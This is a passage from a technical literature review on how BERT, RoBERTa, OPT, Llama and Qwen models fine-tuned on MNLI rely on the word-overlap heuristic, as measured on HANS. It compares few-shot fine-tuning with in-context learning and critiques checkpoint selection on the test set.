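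Subnetworks with half of the components removed stayed within 3 points of the full model on MNLI but differed widely on HANS. For example, their accuracy on clauses introduced by words like "if" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. Some did better on the lexical overlap constructions and others on the constituent ones. With 70% of the components removed, the subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed almost every contradicting HANS pair.

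One explanation for such a mixture comes from research on grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training data and much later starts to generalize, often abruptly. According to this explanation, the network contains separate subnetworks that compete during training, and it generalizes when a compact, general one comes to dominate. If so, the subnetworks should share few components, and the number of components needed to match the full model should shrink as the model begins to generalize.

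Bhaskar and colleagues found the opposite on both counts. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that only followed the heuristic, although randomly chosen subnetworks would almost never all share even one head. The same nine were already in the subnetworks just before the model began to improve on HANS. As it improved, the number of components needed to match its HANS accuracy rose sharply, while the number needed to match its MNLI accuracy stayed about the same.

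Four of the nine heads attend mainly to words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis. Others attend to the previous or next word, or to the marker that separates the sentences. Removing the heads makes the model less robust, even though they appear to implement the overlap heuristic.

| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Prepositional phrase | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb like "believe" |
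|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
| One head outside the nine (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| Three of the nine, in layers 2, 3 and 4 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 4.7% |

Removing a single head halves the accuracy on contradicting pairs with swapped subjects and objects, and removing three nearly eliminates it, while MNLI accuracy falls by only 3 points. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model first learns a core of heads that compute simple features such as word matches, and later adds heads that use those features to compute more abstract ones. A model that rejects "The president advised the doctor" given "The doctor advised the president" still has to find the matching words before it can compare their roles.

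If this picture is right, a few-shot model may have stopped at the stage where it uses only the core. This is an extrapolation, because Bhaskar and colleagues did not examine few-shot or prompted models. They did find that five of the nine heads also belong to the core of a BERT trained on duplicate questions, and they suggest that these heads may already extract word overlap in the pretrained model. That would help explain how 48 examples could bring out the heuristic, since training would only need to connect an existing feature to an answer.

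The same analysis of RoBERTa-base found 11 shared heads, with smaller effects. Removing the most important one lowered accuracy on swapped subjects and objects from 99.4% to 89.8%. A small GPT-2 model generalized poorly to HANS, and its accuracy on some supporting pairs fell late in training, which may mean it had also learned shortcuts for rejecting pairs. Bhaskar and colleagues caution that models with billions of weights may generalize differently.

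### Same data, different outcomes

A model may not learn from the counterexamples in its training data. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* fine-tuned 100 BERT-base models on all of MNLI, starting from the same pretrained weights and making three passes through the data. The models differed only in the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of the classifier head. Their MNLI accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

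The BERT-base runs differed widely on individual HANS constructions. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on swapped subjects and objects, and from 4% to 76% on sentences with prepositional phrases. No run scored above 4% on passives. A researcher could therefore conclude from one run that full training removes the heuristic, and from another that it has no effect. The paper attributes the variation to the many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, which leaves the choice among them to chance.

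Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, averaged the weights of pairs of the same MNLI models in varying proportions and measured the MNLI loss of each mixture. The loss stays low throughout between two models that do well on contradicting lexical overlap pairs, and also between two that do badly. Between a good model and a bad one, the loss rises to a barrier in the middle, so the two kinds of model sit in separate basins, regions of low loss separated by higher loss.

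The models in the larger basin do better on lexical overlap pairs but tend to do worse on the constituent part of HANS. Juneja and colleagues describe them as relying on syntactic heuristics, and the models in the smaller basin as treating a sentence more like an unordered set of words.

They tested whether longer training moves a model from the worse basin to the better one, using models trained on Quora Question Pairs, whose basin predicts their accuracy on PAWS. Some models near the boundary drifted towards the better basin late in training. Models deeper in the worse basin moved further into it, so more training made them less likely to change. The average gain from longer training can therefore hide runs that never recover, and we cannot tell how common such runs are from medians over five or six runs, like those of Bandel and colleagues.

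## Larger models fine-tuned on few examples

The few-shot fine-tuning experiments described so far used models no larger than RoBERTa-large, which has about 350 million weights. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 30 billion weights on 2 to 128 examples. With their smallest models, they found the same pattern as Utama and colleagues, in which more data raised accuracy on ordinary NLI pairs while HANS accuracy stayed low. With their larger models, accuracy rose on both.

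They conclude that few-shot fine-tuned models can generalize well to challenge sets. But the HANS scores behind this conclusion are modest, and the highest ones depend on using HANS itself to choose which version of each model to test.

### The same models, fine-tuned and prompted

Mosbach and colleagues wanted to compare fine-tuning fairly with in-context learning, which leaves the weights unchanged. Earlier comparisons had favoured in-context learning, but they compared GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, with models such as RoBERTa-large, which is 500 times smaller. Mosbach and colleagues used seven OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion weights. Meta pretrained all seven on the same data, so the comparison isolates the effect of size.

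OPT models predict the next word instead of a hidden one, so the blank comes at the end of the prompt. The fine-tuning prompt is the premise, the hypothesis and a question mark, and the model answers "Yes" or "No". The training pairs came from either RTE, which has two labels, or MNLI without its neutral pairs. The more probable of the two words is the answer, so these HANS scores do not depend on a rule for converting three labels to two.

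Mosbach and colleagues tested on only the lexical overlap part of HANS because preliminary runs on the other parts had shown similar trends. They report overall accuracy and do not separate supporting from contradicting pairs.

Each sample had equal numbers of examples per label, so their largest sample of 128 pairs corresponds to K = 64, and the 16 pairs in most of their comparisons correspond to K = 8. They drew ten random samples of each size and trained for 40 passes over each, with the same learning rate as Utama and colleagues. The larger samples did not fit in a prompt for in-context learning, because OPT's input is limited to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 32 RTE examples exceed that.

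### HANS accuracy by model size

A model's HANS accuracy can change a lot during fine-tuning, so the result depends on which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, a researcher tests. Mosbach and colleagues compared the last checkpoint, the one with the best in-distribution accuracy, and the one with the best HANS accuracy.

They publish the 30B model's average in-context scores and, for the other models, the differences between fine-tuning and in-context learning. Combining these gives average HANS scores, accurate to about a point, for fine-tuning on 16 examples.

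| OPT model | MNLI training, checkpoint chosen on MNLI | MNLI training, checkpoint chosen on HANS | RTE training, checkpoint chosen on RTE | RTE training, checkpoint chosen on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 50% | 51% | 50% | 51% |
| 350M | 50% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| 1.3B | 52% | 56% | 53% | 54% |
| 2.7B | 51% | 55% | 53% | 62% |
| 6.7B | 60% | 63% | 63% | 66% |
| 13B | 61% | 65% | 64% | 68% |
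| 30B | 57% | 67% | 59% | 67% |

With checkpoints chosen on in-distribution data, the models up to 2.7B perform close to chance, and the 6.7B model does about 10 points better. Performance does not improve steadily with size beyond that, since the 30B model does worse than the 13B model.

With in-context learning, every OPT model up to 6.7B scored about 50% on HANS, whether the examples came from MNLI or RTE. The 13B model scored about 53%, and the 30B model scored 56.7% with MNLI examples and 60.5% with RTE examples. The fine-tuned 13B model beat the in-context 6.7B model by 14 points with RTE examples and 10 with MNLI examples. It beat the in-context 13B model by 11 and 8 points, respectively. At 30B, the two methods tied with MNLI examples, and fine-tuning was 2 points behind with RTE examples.

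A score of 61% on a balanced test means that the model answers "entailment" 22 percentage points more often on supporting pairs than on contradicting ones. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large had a gap of 25 points on HANS as a whole, and it did best on the lexical-overlap pairs. So the fine-tuned 13B model, with nearly 40 times as many weights, was probably no better on these pairs than RoBERTa-large was before fine-tuning.

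### Choosing checkpoints on the test set

Several of the main figures use the checkpoint that scored best on HANS. For the 30B model, this choice adds 10 points with MNLI training and 8 with RTE training, which accounts for its entire advantage over in-context learning on HANS. The averages for 16 examples do not support Mosbach and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning beats in-context learning at 30B both in-distribution and on the challenge set. With RTE training and checkpoints chosen on RTE, fine-tuning is 1 point ahead on RTE but 2 points behind on HANS. With checkpoints chosen on HANS, it is 6 points ahead on HANS but 2 points behind on RTE. With MNLI training, fine-tuning is 6 to 10 points behind in-context learning on MNLI, depending on how the checkpoints are chosen. The conclusion may still hold with larger samples.

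They acknowledge that choosing checkpoints on a large challenge set is unrealistic, since anyone with that much labelled data could train on it. They therefore tested a smaller set. For the 13B model trained on 128 examples, accuracy on 50 random HANS pairs had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full set. This makes the method practical, but a researcher would still need to know which heuristic to look for.

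The last checkpoint is the most relevant for comparison with Utama and colleagues because they fixed their training settings in advance. After MNLI training, the last checkpoint typically did poorly on HANS. A larger model could do well on HANS partway through training and lose that accuracy by the end, although its training sample never changed. That looks more like the decline in RoBERTa-large than the main result does. After RTE training, some last checkpoints did well on HANS.

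The averages also hide large differences between runs. With MNLI examples in context, the 30B model averaged 57% on HANS, but its best run reached 72%, and only four of the ten runs did well. HANS accuracy also varied widely among the fine-tuned runs, which differed only in their training samples, and in some 13B runs it changed sharply after about 75 steps. Ten runs are enough to show that the 6.7B and 13B models differ from the smallest ones, but a difference of 3 or 4 points between two large models means little.

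Other work favours in-context learning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) gave pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that in-context learning can generalize more flexibly than fine-tuning, with exceptions. Their tests include reversals of relations seen in training, which is a different kind of generalization from rejecting a misleading NLI pair, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

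### More examples, LoRA and Pythia

As the number of fine-tuning examples grew towards 128, HANS accuracy rose in the larger OPT models and stayed low in the smallest ones. Mosbach and colleagues plot these results with checkpoints chosen on HANS, but report the same trend with checkpoints chosen on in-distribution data.

The larger models are unlikely to have learned from counterexamples to reject misleading pairs. Based on the MNLI counts in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, even the largest samples would contain a pair that contradicts the lexical overlap heuristic only about one time in 12. The knowledge these models use to reject such pairs must come mostly from pretraining, and the few examples probably teach them to apply it to the question.

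The method of fine-tuning made some difference. In a test with 16 RTE examples, models with a new classifier head did worse overall than models trained through a prompt. Mosbach and colleagues also tried LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small number of extra ones. For each weight matrix $W$ that it adapts, the model uses

$$W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, and only these change during training. LoRA gave nearly the same results as training every weight. This does not rule out forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning, because the added matrices can change the model's behaviour even though $W$ stays the same. These comparisons also used checkpoints chosen on HANS.

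The Pythia models, another family pretrained on a single shared dataset, gave similar results with RTE. With 16 examples and checkpoints chosen on RTE, fine-tuning scored 2, 5, 0, 8 and 6 points higher than in-context learning on HANS for models with 410 million, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters, respectively. The fine-tuned models improved greatly with more data. The advantage of fine-tuning is therefore not limited to OPT, but the Pythia runs did not include MNLI, the training set that produced the decline in RoBERTa-large.

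The results on duplicate questions provide no useful evidence on whether learning the task strengthens the heuristic, because most of the models did not learn it. Only 10 of the 70 OPT models fine-tuned on 16 Quora pairs scored higher than always giving the most common label.

A small follow-up had similar results for the smaller OPT models. In *Efficient LLM Context Distillation*, Upadhayaya, Osti and colleagues (2024) trained four models of up to 2.7B parameters to reproduce the answers that the same models gave with examples in the prompt. After training on MNLI, the models scored between 51.5% and 54.8% on HANS. Each figure averages four runs on only 100 test pairs, so the scores are hard to tell apart from guessing. The researchers also report fixing bugs in Mosbach and colleagues' code but do not describe them, so it is unclear whether the bugs affected the published results.

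### Was RoBERTa-large too small?

Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Utama and colleagues to the smaller size of RoBERTa-large. Their own results give this some support. After 16 examples, OPT-350M, which has about as many weights as RoBERTa-large, scored about 50% on HANS, while OPT models with 6.7 billion weights or more did better.

But RoBERTa-large correctly rejects 92.4% of the contradicting lexical overlap pairs after six passes through all of MNLI, so it is large enough to overcome the heuristic on the part of HANS that Mosbach and colleagues used. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* reports that even the much smaller BERT-base does significantly better on HANS after more than ten passes than after the usual three. It is more likely that a larger model needs fewer examples to get past the heuristic, or that it has already learned more of the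 necessary grammar in pretraining.

Model size is also a poor guide to HANS accuracy across model families. OPT-2.7B is nearly eight times the size of RoBERTa-large, but it scored close to chance on HANS after fine-tuning on 16 examples, while RoBERTa-large scored well above chance with no examples. The two models also differ in their pretraining data and objective.

The two studies also differ in several other ways that could affect the results.

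| | Utama and colleagues | Mosbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | RoBERTa-large, fills in blanks | OPT, seven sizes, predicts the next word |
| Training pairs in total | 48 to 1,536 | 2 to 128 |
| MNLI labels | Three | Two, without neutral pairs |
| Part of HANS | All, with each half also plotted separately | Lexical overlap, total accuracy only |
| HANS score before training | 62.6% | None |
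| Checkpoint | Settings fixed in advance | Chosen on in-distribution data or on HANS, or the last one |

The most important gap is the lack of a score before training. Utama and colleagues found a decline from 62.6%, but without a zero-shot score for OPT, there is no way to tell whether its larger models declined or improved. The in-context results suggest that most OPT models had little resistance to word-overlap heuristics before fine-tuning, since all but the two largest scored about 50%, which is chance, and so could hardly get worse. A rise from 50% to 61% in one model is compatible with a fall from 62.6% to 54.8% in another, and it does not show that fine-tuning leaves a model that starts out strong unharmed.

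Size also does not protect a model when the heuristic consistently predicts the right label in its training data. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which is 20 times the size of RoBERTa-large, with a classifier head. It started with six models trained on between 0 and 391,722 MNLI pairs, then trained each on 18,020 to 73,080 more. One of the added sets was deliberately biased so that all of its entailed pairs, and none of its other pairs, had complete word overlap. Training on this set drove accuracy on contradicting lexical overlap pairs sharply towards zero.

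Ordinary data had less consistent effects on the same model. When the extra pairs were synthetic (written by another Llama-2-7B), only the model that had started with 20,000 pairs gained MNLI accuracy while losing HANS accuracy. The fully trained model also lost a good deal of HANS accuracy, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of extra data. Real MNLI pairs usually helped HANS accuracy more, or hurt it less, than synthetic ones. Apart from the untrained starting point, which had a random classifier head, every model had seen at least 5,000 pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about the few-shot range.

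### Llama and Qwen on 1,000 examples

The most recent results on few-shot fine-tuning and HANS come from Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI pairs, a sample size between Utama and colleagues' K = 256 and K = 512 settings. They merged neutral and contradiction into one label and tested on all 30,000 HANS pairs. Unlike Mosbach and colleagues, they did not use HANS to choose a model.

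| Model and training | MNLI | HANS, all | HANS, supporting | HANS, contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 92.0% | 69.6% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction | 91.7% | 70.6% | 98.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, contrastive | 91.5% | 73.1% | 98.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | 92.8% | 72.2% | 99.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with instruction | 92.8% | 71.5% | 99.5% | 43.4% |
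| Qwen 2.5 7B, contrastive | 92.9% | 74.7% | 99.0% | 50.3% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, both models accept nearly every supporting pair, but they also answer "entailment" for 61% (Llama) and 55% (Qwen) of the contradicting ones. The word-overlap heuristic therefore persists in models more than 20 times the size of RoBERTa-large, although it is much weaker. These models scored about 70% on HANS after training on 1,000 pairs, while RoBERTa-large scored 54.8% after training on 1,536. Tu and colleagues needed all of MNLI to get 74.1% from RoBERTa-base and 77.1% from RoBERTa-large.

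The gap between BERT and the Llama and Qwen models is larger. In *UNMASK*, a variant of product of experts designed to counter such shortcuts raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. Llama and Qwen scored higher with ordinary training on far fewer examples. A random sample of 1,000 MNLI pairs contains, on average, fewer than one counterexample to the lexical overlap heuristic, so their advantage must come largely from pretraining.

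As with OPT, there is no zero-shot score to show whether the 1,000 examples made the models more or less reliant on overlap. Merging the labels may also have helped, because about two thirds of the training pairs became non-entailments, which could have made the models less likely to answer "entailment". Merging also makes the MNLI scores look higher than three-label scores.

The other rows test whether a written description of the heuristic can reduce it. Putting an instruction before each training example, which told the model not to answer "entailment" merely because the words match, made little difference. The contrastive method uses each example three times: alone, after that instruction, and after a misleading instruction to rely on matching words. Its loss is

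$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_+ - \gamma L_-),$$

where $L_0$, $L_+$ and $L_-$ are the losses on the correct answer in those three cases, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the two extra terms, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. Lowering $L$ makes the correct answer more likely after the good instruction and less likely after the misleading one. At test time the model sees neither.

Accuracy on contradicting pairs rose by 8 points for Llama and 5 for Qwen, with almost no loss on MNLI. Gao, Zhang and colleagues used three random seeds but give no spread for these scores, and other HANS experiments have varied by more than that between runs. For Qwen, $d'$ is about 2.3 with and without the contrastive terms, so a stricter cut-off for "entailment" would explain the gain equally well. (With supporting scores this close to 100%, $d'$ is only a rough guide.)

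Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested newer open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and OLMo 3. They prompted the models instead of fine-tuning them, and did not use HANS. When they deleted every noun from the test sentences, the open models kept 47% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on *Adversarial NLI*, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models.

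Size made little difference to this in OLMo 3, whose 7B and 32B versions trained on the same data and kept 68% and 70% on MNLI. To check whether the models had simply memorized MNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026. Two language models not included in the test wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some without its usual cues. All eight large models tested kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the others. Current models can thus still exploit surface cues in MNLI-style data, though mostly cues in the wording of the hypothesis rather than word overlap.
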